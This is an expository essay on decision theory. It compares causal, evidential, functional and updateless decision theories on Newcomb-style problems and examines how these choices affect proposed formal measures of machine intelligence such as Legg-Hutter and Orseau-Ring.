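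Yudkowsky argues that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ even for a causal reasoner. Before the prediction, she would gladly commit to taking one box. She would have no reason to commit to abstaining from smoking, even in advance, because abstaining doesn't remove the lesion. A causal theorist can agree that commitments influence predictors but not lesions, and still insist that after the prediction the agent can't change what is in the box or whether she has the lesion.

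The tickle defense lets EDT recommend smoking in the lesion case, since an agent who already feels the desire to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. But as Eells found, the same defense can make EDT recommend two-boxing. EDT recommends both smoking and one-boxing only if the agent knows about the desire that the lesion causes but not about whatever the predictor detected. This could happen if the predictor scanned her brain or worked out where her deliberation would lead. But she would then lose her reason for taking one box if she learned what the predictor knew.

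Yudkowsky's example of Newcomb's Soda removes the tickle. Participants in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. People who got the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of people who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda. At the moment of choice, the evidential values are:

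- eat chocolate: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000
- eat vanilla: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000

So EDT recommends chocolate. But before the sodas are assigned, committing to a flavor gives no evidence about which soda she will get, so committing to chocolate is worth $500,000 and committing to vanilla $501,000. An evidential reasoner would therefore pay to commit to vanilla, much as a causal reasoner would pay to commit to one box.

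Ellery Eells objected that the smoking lesion is contrived because the agent has to be unsure of her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and they add that the example is unfair to EDT, because in a population where everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers stop using it. Newcomb's Soda has a similar problem. If the agent knows that EDT will make her eat chocolate whichever soda she drank, her choice is no evidence about the soda, and the 90% figure doesn't apply to her.

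They prefer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner has heard a rumor that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two situations: she has no termites and would pay if she got the letter, or she has termites and would refuse. The letter explains all this. Once she has it, paying proves that she has no termites, and refusing proves that she does. EDT therefore recommends paying, even if she has perfect self-knowledge.

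Paying has no effect on the termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would pay lose an average of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990, and people who would refuse lose 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000. An evidentialist can point out that among people who get the letter, those who pay lose far less, but this is because the predictor sends it to people who would pay only if their houses have no termites. This case is stronger evidence against EDT than the lesion case because the tickle defense fails here.

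### Timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends one-boxing without also recommending that people avoid harmless acts just because those acts are evidence of something bad. In his timeless decision theory, the agent treats her decision as the output of an abstract computation, which other things in the world may also be running or modelling. Functional decision theory (FDT), which he and Soares presented in 2017, develops the same idea.

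The difference from CDT lies in what the agent imagines changing. A causal reasoner imagines a different physical act, along with whatever that act would cause. A functional reasoner imagines that her decision procedure produced a different output from the same beliefs and goals. She then imagines changes in everything that depends on that output, including other people's accurate models of her. In symbols, the two theories choose the act a that gives the highest value of

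CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), observations)

FDT: E(V | do(output of FDT on these inputs = a))

E(V | …) is expected utility, and "do" means setting a variable from outside, as in the causal graphs described earlier. The inputs in the second formula are the agent's model of the world and her observations.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Someone who imagines the sum having a different answer should imagine both calculators showing that answer. When two systems' behavior depends on the same function because both compute it, Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation subjunctive dependence.

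In Newcomb's problem, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure, so her act and the forecast both depend on what that procedure outputs.
2. If the output is "one box", she takes one box and the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. This is worth $990,000.
3. If the output is "both boxes", she takes both and the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full. This is worth $11,000.
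4. The first output is better, so she takes one box.

By the end she is almost certain that the million is there, but she still leaves the other box, because when she imagines taking both, she imagines her procedure giving a different output and the predictor having foreseen it. She doesn't believe that her choice sends anything back in time.

FDT recommends smoking because the lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning. A different output from the agent's decision procedure would change whether she smokes but not her chance of cancer. The lesion affects what she wants, and she can't tell whether she has it. The procedure she is considering controls her act only if she has the lesion, so if her probability of having it is p, smoking comes out better by p × $1,000.

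The theory also applies to copies. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* describes a trade in which two players each hold a token worth $100 to themselves and $200 to the other player. Each must decide, without communicating, whether to give the token to the other. If the other player gives with probability p, keeping is worth 200p + 100 and giving is worth 200p, so CDT recommends keeping. CDT still recommends this when the other player is an exact copy who is certain to make the same choice, so two causal reasoners get $100 each. A functional reasoner compares both copies giving ($200 each) with both keeping ($100 each), and gives.

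According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), CDT goes wrong because its causal map has no model of the agent's own decision function. A causal theorist could add one and still take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues include the decision rule in their graphs, and CDT cuts the link between that rule and the act. The dispute is therefore over whether the agent should imagine changing the rule or only the act.

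FDT's recommendation also depends on why the predictor is accurate, whereas EDT requires only that the predictor is right 99% of the time about people like the agent. If the predictor goes by birthplace and height, a different output from the agent's procedure would leave the forecast unchanged, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal's predictor, which uses the past choices of people in the same group, is harder to classify because those people may have reasoned as the agent does, and FDT has no agreed rule for how similar their reasoning must be.

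### When both boxes are transparent

FDT gives its most surprising advice in a version where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 when she sees that both boxes are full. If she sees the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, but FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

The calculation compares two ways an agent can respond to a full box. It assumes that the predictor is 99% accurate and that the agent will take both boxes if the million is missing.

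| Response to seeing the million | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 |

When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the predictor would have foreseen it and she would probably be looking at an empty box. She knows the box is full, but FDT doesn't let her use this to rule out that scenario.

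Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes this feature central. The agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation, and judges it by the probabilities she had before observing anything. MacDermott and colleagues attribute FDT's choice in the transparent case to this "updatelessness" and note that an updateless version of CDT would also take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, though they use the simpler version in their paper.

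To make the advice more appealing, they compare it to a problem from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you agree to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't make you pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying. Once you are safe, paying gains you nothing, so CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. If you know this about yourself, you can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave you behind.

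The structure is the same. The ride corresponds to the million, and paying the driver to leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares report that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and suggest that the difference comes from how the stories are told. Another explanation is that people think they owe the driver something. A person who cares about keeping promises has a reason to pay even under CDT, but nobody has promised the predictor anything. The comparison is a fair test only for someone who cares about nothing but money and survival, and it is less obvious that such a person should pay.

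With these cases, the theories compare as follows. The row for EDT assumes that the tickle defense doesn't apply.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Transparent boxes | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Smoke | Both boxes | Refuse |
| EDT | One box | Abstain | Both boxes | Pay |
| FDT | One box | Smoke | One box | Refuse |

### Schwarz's criticisms and the replies

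The philosopher Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal, which rejected it, and he later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He finds some of FDT's advice "insane". Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT can recommend refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it.

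A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. The commenter's example was a $1 demand backed by a threat of $100,000 in damage. Suppose the blackmailer always targets people who would pay, and mistakenly targets a fraction e of those who would refuse. Being someone who pays costs $1, and being someone who refuses costs e × $100,000 on average. So FDT recommends paying if e is above 1 in 100,000 and refusing if it is below. The commenter is right that FDT doesn't always recommend refusing, but Schwarz needs only one case in which it does, such as a blackmailer whose error rate is below that threshold.

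Another defender, quoted by a commenter, suggested that the person who seems to be facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical version of you, whose response determines whether the real you gets blackmailed. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Schwarz may be wrong to be so sure if the blackmailer runs conscious simulations, as in Neal's argument about simulated choosers. But FDT is supposed to give the same advice when the blackmailer reasons about you without simulating anyone, and the suggestion doesn't help in that case.

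Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment about blackmail from neutral premises. He also concedes that purely selfish people who follow FDT often end up with more money on average than those who follow CDT, but he would rather compare how well people do once they face a given problem. In that comparison, anyone who can see the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

A smaller example in the comments makes one-boxing in the transparent case less attractive. As Schwarz restates it, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she would have paid only $10 if she had worked out that FDT recommends keeping the $9. FDT now recommends giving it back, since that leaves Fred with $11 rather than $10. But Fred already has the $20, and Alice can't take it from him. The structure matches the transparent boxes, with $11 in place of the million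 and $9 in place of the thousand. Without a life-changing prize, it is much harder to see why Fred should hand over the money.

Schwarz also denies that following FDT always leaves you better off. In a case he calls Procreation, you are deciding whether to have children and know that doing so would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might never have existed, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, and you end up worse off than someone who follows CDT.

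One defender replied that your father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence depended on it too. Another complained that the comparison is unfair, because FDT users risk not existing and CDT users don't. Schwarz answered that you need only have *reason to believe* that your father faced the same choice, and he asked for FDT to be properly applied to the case. Nobody in the exchange did this, which would require working out how closely your father's decision depends on the procedure you are using now.

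This difficulty reflects a more basic problem with the theory. A procedure's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If FDT in fact outputs "one box", then imagining that it outputs "both boxes" means imagining that a mathematical truth is false. Schwarz has three worries about this:

- In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million, or a round square.
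- If the agent stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts them, her credences no longer obey the laws of probability. Joyce's proof that rational preferences maximize expected utility assumes that they do, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't simply adapt it to FDT as they claim.
- It is unclear what else should change. If FDT had given a different answer in this problem, would it still give the same answers in others?

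Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. They also say the agent only needs to know how the predictor's forecast would change if her output were different. For now, they assume she already has a graph showing what depends on her procedure, just as a causal reasoner needs a graph of causes and effects.

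The graph is enough for Newcomb's problem because everyone agrees that the forecast would match the output, but it is less helpful in general. Statisticians have methods for discovering causes from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody has a comparable method for discovering subjunctive dependence. The comparison with conjectures is also imperfect, because a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, while the agent may already be almost certain what her procedure will output.

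Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." It is not mathematically impossible, because some possible agents do choose A. Adopting it would bring FDT closer to Gauthier's view and to Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", which Schwarz criticizes the paper for not discussing. It would also return the argument to whether a good disposition makes the resulting act rational.

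Schwarz would make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it wants and leaving CDT alone. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, and someone who cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as her own will stay silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A defender objected that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. This approach also doesn't help an agent that wants only money in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz accepts that his agent would still take both boxes there, but he thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours.

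## The Newcomb objection to a causal measure of intelligence

When a programmer writes an agent's code, she determines how it will act in situations she will never see. If the agent may meet a predictor, she has to decide whether it should take one box or both, and CDT and EDT can imply different choices. A formula for measuring intelligence raises the same problem, because scoring programs also ranks the ones she could write.

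*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, defines an intelligence measure based on each decision theory and uses Newcomb's problem as an objection to the causal measure. It starts from an older measure of intelligence that does not allow for a predictor of the agent's program.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine or animal, whatever its senses or body. They defined intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a formula.

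In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the exchange builds up a history:

o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ …

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history so far. The environment, μ, does the same for each possible next observation and reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. A good agent always guesses one, because that is right half the time, while zero and two are each right only a quarter of the time.

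V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total can't exceed 1. The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments of this kind. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

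Suppose a guessing game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 30 (both figures are invented). A chess computer that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores about one in a billion. A basic learning program that earns half the reward in the guessing game and nothing at chess scores about one in 2,000. Legg and Hutter rank a simple learner above IBM's chess computer Deep Blue for a similar reason.

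AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, starts with the weights in the formula, and adjusts them as its history grows. Before each action it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because there is no general method for computing K. Legg and Hutter also accept that the ranking of two agents can change with the reference machine, the idealized computer whose programs they use to measure complexity.

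Legg and Hutter want the measure to reward good reasoning on average, and they don't expect an intelligent choice to succeed every time. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" He hands you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. By the thirteenth note you have learned to say yes, but this time he will shoot you if you do. Legg and Hutter hold that yes is still the intelligent answer, even though someone too dim to notice the pattern might say no and live.

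### Why a predictor doesn't fit

Legg and Hutter's environments react to the agent's actions but have no access to its program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons, and doesn't think the game is simulating him. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI has beliefs only about the environment and assumes its choice of policy is independent of the environment.

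Suppose we try to write Newcomb's problem as one of these environments, with the dollars scaled down to keep the total reward below 1. The environment must fill the opaque box or leave it empty before the agent acts, based only on the history so far. If the agent hasn't yet done anything, the box is equally likely to be full for every agent, so two-boxers earn $1,000 more than one-boxers on average.

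The environment could instead set the payment after the agent chooses. Paying the million to 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers would reproduce the usual winnings exactly. But the choice would then cause the payment, so CDT would recommend taking one box too. The environment could also run many rounds and fill the box according to the agent's earlier choices. But taking one box would then build a reputation, which a proper Newcomb problem rules out.

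An environment that reacts only to actions cannot reproduce even the winnings when both boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. An agent that finds the box empty never shows what it would have done with a full one. The environment therefore has to show the million equally often to agents that would leave the $1,000 and agents that would take it.

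*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) removes the restriction by letting the environment run the agent's program. In one example, one agent always performs action *a*. A second agent does the same, except that it would perform *b* if it found that it had just performed *b*. This never happens, so the two agents behave identically in any ordinary environment and the Legg-Hutter measure gives them the same score. An environment that can run their programs can determine what each would do in that impossible situation, and give a reward of 1 to the agent that would perform *a* and 0 to the other. Such environments can include Newcomb's predictor, and Alexander and colleagues report that one-boxing is then the best strategy.

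A program can also affect the world other than through its chosen actions. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a box of ten prizes that destroys itself if it detects too much heat. An agent can take one prize easily, or all ten by doing a very long calculation, which may overheat its computer. Whether it can get all ten depends on its hardware and on how it does the calculation. Soares concludes that the Legg-Hutter measure can't include this game, because an environment in the measure receives only the agent's final action.

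The 2013 post calls the separation of agent and environment the "duality (anvil) problem". In this framework, nothing that happens in the environment can alter the agent, so an agent designed for the framework would have no reason to avoid a falling anvil.

### Placing the agent inside the universe

In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that any intelligent program we write will be part of the world and computed by it. Orseau and Ring based a measure of intelligence on this observation in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They also wanted to account for limited computing power, since an actual agent built to maximize the Legg-Hutter score would calculate forever and never act.

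They got there in stages:

1. They began with a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which compares only programs that can run on a given machine. If a program hasn't chosen an action in time, the machine performs a default one.
2. They then moved the agent's code and memory into the universe, which can read and change both. At this stage an unlimited computer outside the universe still runs the code.
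3. Finally they had the universe run the code as well. The laws of that universe now determine how much computing the agent can do.

The value of a history that begins with a given program is

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) × [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]

Here π_t is whatever occupies the agent's part of the universe at step t, and π_<t is the record of what occupied it earlier. ρ gives the probability of each next state, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight for step t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length. The formula has no separate actions and observations, because everything that happens to the agent is part of the universe's computation.

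Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the universe as a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, with the agent as a pattern in one small square. The agent's utility is 1 at each step while one part of its pattern, called the "heart", survives. Other patterns, called gliders, cross the grid and can destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may have to learn to avoid gliders.

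An environment that contains the agent's code can also discriminate against that agent. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the same point about decision theories.

Two remarks by Orseau and Ring lead directly to the 2013 post. They say that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice in this framework, since the universe's laws determine everything the program then does. They also note that one can ask which universes would have been most likely to produce a given program, but they don't try to give an answer, which an evidential measure requires.

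Orseau and Ring's formula leaves ρ unspecified. According to the post, the framework is too general without some constraint on ρ, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Soares complains that Orseau and Ring leave us to supply a ρ that already describes our beliefs about the universe. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ.

### A program found at time t

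The 2013 post fills this gap with a prior, which assigns probabilities to different universes before any further evidence. The prior is based on the Solomonoff distribution, which generates a universe by running a random program and so gives simpler universes more weight.

Most universes in the Solomonoff distribution contain nothing like the agent's computer. The post therefore adds a rough model, D, of how the universe works. D might describe only the machine that will run the agent, specifying how the machine's memory changes from one step to the next but allowing any input signal. The prior then keeps only universes that obey D up to a time t. After t, a universe may do anything, including destroy the machine. A later t means that the universe has followed D for longer, so t represents how much evidence there is for D.

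The post also considers more detailed models, which give probabilities for what happens next. In a reply to a comment, its author recommends putting as much knowledge as possible into D. This reduces the effect of the choice of reference machine, which can change how the Legg-Hutter measure ranks agents.

The agent is a program, Q, stored in some part of the universe at time t. The utility, U, depends on the history of the whole universe. It needn't come from a reward signal, so an agent can't raise its score just by tampering with its own inputs. There are two ways to calculate Q's expected utility:

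evidential score: I_EDT(Q) = E(U | the program at t is Q)

causal score: I_CDT(Q) = E(U | do(the program at t is Q))

The evidential score is the probability-weighted average utility of the universes in the prior that contain Q at time t. For the causal score, we write Q into every universe in the prior at time t, replacing whatever would otherwise have been there, and then take the average. The post calls this insertion a "divine intervention". It happens regardless of the universe's earlier history and leaves that history unchanged.

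The evidential score is the value EDT would give to the decision to create Q, and the causal score is the value CDT would give to it. The person deciding could be a programmer about to enter code into a robot. The post also suggests treating natural selection as if it had "decided" on human DNA.

### The objection

In the post's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent discovers that its universe contains another agent, Ω, which placed utility in two boxes before time t. Ω had predicted whether the agent would take one box or both, and adjusted the contents so that taking one would be better. Programs that take both boxes get a higher causal score, even if the agent knows all this. The post counts this as a failure and describes it as part of the standard criticism of CDT.

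The post gives no figures, so this example uses the usual ones to show how the scores differ. Suppose a programmer will write either a one-boxer or a two-boxer at time t, and the prior makes the two programs equally likely. Before t, a predictor studies the programmer and forecasts which program she will write. Whichever program she will write, the forecast is right 99% of the time. The predictor puts money in the opaque box only if it forecasts the one-boxer. Utility equals dollars.

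For the evidential scores, we consider only the universes in which she writes the program in question:

- one-boxer: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- two-boxer: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The causal scores depend on the overall prior probability that the box is full, which is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Writing in a program at time t doesn't change this probability, because the predictor decided earlier whether to fill the box.

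- one-boxer: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000
- two-boxer: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

The intervention makes the predictor seem much less accurate than it is. Its forecasts match what the programmer would have written, but they are right only half the time when somebody else inserts the program.

An agent cannot overcome this by learning about the predictor. Q can include instructions for what to do if it discovers that someone has predicted its choice, but the causal score holds the contents of the box fixed when comparing possible instructions. "Take both" is therefore better than "take one" by $1,000, whatever Q has discovered about how the predictor works. In the universes that the causal score covers, a correct forecast of an inserted program is a coincidence.

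The objection holds even if predictors of this kind are very rare. If they appear in one universe in a billion, instructions to take both boxes add only a millionth of a dollar to a program's causal score. But a program can follow those instructions when it meets such a predictor and behave differently everywhere else, so the program with the highest causal score will include them as long as storing them doesn't lower the score.

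### A predictor that reads the finished program

The post puts the filling of the boxes before t and doesn't say what happens if the predictor waits. That follows from the definition of the causal score, though. Suppose that the predictor reads Q after t, forecasts what it will do with the same 99% accuracy, and only then fills the box. The intervention still writes Q in at time t, but the predictor now reads what it wrote. The causal scores become

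- one-boxer: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- two-boxer: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

These scores equal the evidential scores. The programmer's choice of code now influences what goes into the box, so a causal reasoner in her position would write a program that takes one box, just as a causal reasoner facing the boxes herself would commit to taking one box before the prediction if she could.

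If the predictor makes its forecast from notes it took about the programmer before t, the intervention can't affect that forecast, even if the predictor fills the box after t.

| Basis of the forecast | When the box is filled | Causal score, one-boxer | Causal score, two-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of the programmer | Before t | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Old notes on the programmer | After t | 500,000 | 501,000 |
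| The program itself | After t | 990,000 | 11,000 |

The program with the highest causal score therefore need not follow CDT. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes once it faces them, even if the predictor has just read its code. The causal score evaluates the whole program as of time t, before the predictor reads it. For the same reason, a program that leaves a visible $1,000 behind in the transparent version scores higher than one that takes everything, 990,010 against 11,000, as long as the predictor reads the program after t. The extra 10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the first program finds the million missing and takes the $1,000.

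So the ordinary Newcomb problem may not count against the causal measure. If we score human DNA, as the post suggests, we could let t be the moment of conception. The predictor examines the participant decades later. If DNA makes any difference to how people choose, and the examination detects this, DNA that inclines people toward one box can get the higher causal score. But if we let Q be the state of the participant's brain as she enters the room with the boxes, the prediction comes before t, and a brain state that leads to two-boxing scores $1,000 more. The verdict on the same person in the same situation can therefore depend on which starting point we choose for the agent.

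The measure gives no natural way to choose t. A later t means more evidence for D, which is an advantage if we want the agent to rely on its hardware. But it also leaves more time for somebody to predict the program before t, and the causal score ignores the connection between the program and any such prediction.

### Whether the causal score is wrong

People could plausibly predict what a program will do before it exists. Someone who has worked with a programmer for years might guess whether her next program will take one box or two, and guessing slightly better than chance would be enough for the evidential scores to favor the one-boxer. The objection therefore applies to cases that could arise, but whether the causal score is wrong about them depends on whether one-boxing is rational, which is disputed.

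The programmer faces Newcomb's problem herself, because the predictor has studied her and filled the box before she chooses between the two programs. A defender of CDT thinks she should write the two-boxer, and so will accept the causal scores of 500,000 for the one-boxer and 501,000 for the two-boxer. The post doesn't add an argument for one-boxing, so someone who accepts Lewis's reply that the riches were reserved for the irrational has no new reason to abandon that reply.

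A critic might answer that a measure of intelligence has a different purpose from a theory of choice. Legg and Hutter set out to measure an ability to achieve goals, and in universes with these predictors, one-boxing programs nearly always get the million and two-boxing programs almost never do. The example of the $10 notes doesn't excuse the two-boxer, because the person who gets shot could not have known that this answer would be different. The two-boxing program, however, can know about the predictor and work out that programs like it end up with $1,000.

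But an ability is normally something that makes a difference to the result. We would test a mechanic by giving her a broken car and seeing how much better it runs afterwards. We wouldn't give her credit for working in a garage whose customers bring in new cars. The causal score measures programs the same way, and by that standard the two-boxer adds $1,000 to whatever its universe already contained. I see no neutral way to decide between these two ideas of ability, because choosing one means taking a side in the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers.

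### What a program can learn from its own existence

The causal score has another weakness, which doesn't depend on one-boxing. Because the intervention writes Q into every universe regardless of that universe's history, the presence of Q is no evidence about that history. A program that scores well therefore can't infer from its own code where it came from.

A made-up case shows how this can lead to bad choices. Half of the universes in the prior contain a wet planet and half a dry one. Designers give their robots a joint-sealing routine 90% of the time on wet planets and 10% of the time on dry ones. A robot with this routine has to fit either floats or wheels before it can look outside. Floats are worth 100 on a wet planet, wheels are worth 150 on a dry one, and each is worth nothing on the other kind of planet. Designers on both kinds of planet are equally likely to program either choice.

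| Program with the sealing routine | Evidential score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Fits floats | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| Fits wheels | 0.1 × 150 = 15 | 0.5 × 150 = 75 |

Wheels get a higher causal score, even though nine out of ten robots with the sealing routine are on wet planets. This example has no predictor, and nobody in it rewards irrationality.

CDT doesn't make this mistake. A robot that followed CDT would notice the sealing routine, conclude that its planet was probably wet, and fit floats. CDT holds fixed the probabilities of things the agent can't affect, but it lets the agent use all its evidence to set them. The causal score goes wrong because it treats the whole program as the decision, including parts the robot should treat as evidence.

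Defenders of the measure could add more information to D. If the designers know that their planet is wet, they can include that in the model, and floats then score 100 and wheels score 0. This works when somebody knows the relevant facts and writes them down, but it helps less with natural selection, where nobody supplies a model. An animal's lungs are good evidence that there is air, but if the score is calculated by inserting the animal from outside, the lungs don't count as evidence unless D already includes the air.

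### Credit for a good universe

The evidential score lets a program learn from its existence, but it has the opposite fault. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* points out that this score gives more weight to universes in which Q is likely. A program can therefore score well because it tends to exist in good universes, even if it does nothing to make them good.

Suppose that, before the program adds anything, one universe in ten is rich, worth $1,000,000, and the rest are poor, worth nothing. In rich universes, programmers write an idle program 90% of the time and a useful one 10% of the time. In poor universes, these figures are reversed. The useful program adds $1,000 wherever it runs, and the idle program adds nothing.

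The probability of finding the idle program is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and half of that comes from rich universes. The probability of finding the useful program is 0.82, of which only 0.01 (about 1.2%) comes from rich universes.

| Program | Evidential score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Useful | about 13,200 | 101,000 |

The evidential score rates the idle program as nearly forty times as intelligent as the useful one. This case has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with wealth in place of good health. The tickle defense would require a further fact about the programmer that already revealed whether her universe was rich. The score depends only on Q and the prior, so it can use such a fact only if D includes it.

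Wyeth and Hutter find the same effect in joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions, like its observations, as something the laws of its universe must explain. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that made that action likely. With the figures above, such an agent would raise its probability of being in a rich universe from 10% to 50% when it considered idling. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory. Ordinary AIXI avoids the effect by assuming that its policy is independent of the environment, which also rules out a predictor.

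In both Newcomb's problem and the case of the idle program, the causal score ignores a correlation between the program and something that happened earlier. Critics want the score to count the correlation with the predictor's forecast, but few of them would want it to count the correlation with wealth. FDT offers a way to separate the two, because the predictor models what the program will do and the wealth doesn't depend on any such model. The post attempts a replacement based on the related UDT, but *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, by the same author, later calls that attempt unsatisfactory.

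## Measures proposed in place of the causal one

The LessWrong author who defined the causal and evidential scores tried several replacements in 2013 and 2014. Each time, the difficulty was deciding what to hold fixed while supposing that the agent's program is Q.

### Estimating utility in a limited time

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* ends with a proposal based on updateless decision theory (UDT). In the Solomonoff distribution, a random program R supplies the laws of a universe, and a list of random numbers η determines the outcome of every chance event. Together they determine the whole history, including the agent's program Q at time t and the final utility U. Someone with R, η and unlimited time could calculate both Q and U, so being told Q would add nothing, but with limited time, it might help a great deal in calculating U.

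The proposal compares two estimates of U. Each comes from whichever program has the smallest average squared error among those that finish within T steps.

- U_T uses only R and η.
- U*_T uses R, η and Q.

The gain from learning Q, averaged over the universes that contain Q, can be written

u(Q, T) = E(U*_T − U_T | the program at t is Q)

The gain is about zero if the time limit T is tiny, because there is no time to use the information, or if T is huge, because the calculation reveals Q anyway. T* is the value of T with the largest gain. It was intended to be the point at which one can't yet work out Q from the physics but can work out what Q would lead to. Q counts as maximally UDT-intelligent if, in the universes that produce Q, no other program would give a higher estimate at T*.

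The post doesn't apply this condition to the boxes. In the earlier case, a programmer is equally likely to write a one-boxer or a two-boxer, and a predictor who studied her before t is right 99% of the time. Suppose the predictor used a shortcut, so the forecast takes less time to calculate than the program does.

| Time limit | Gain for the one-boxer | Gain for the two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Too short to use any information | 0 | 0 |
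| Long enough to understand the game, but not to calculate the forecast | +489,500 | −489,500 |
| Long enough to calculate the forecast, but not the program | −19.80 | +19.80 |
| Long enough to calculate everything | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the estimate without Q is 500,500. Learning that Q is the one-boxer raises it to 990,000, and learning that Q is the two-boxer lowers it to 11,000. In the third row, the estimate already reflects what is in the box, so learning Q changes it little.

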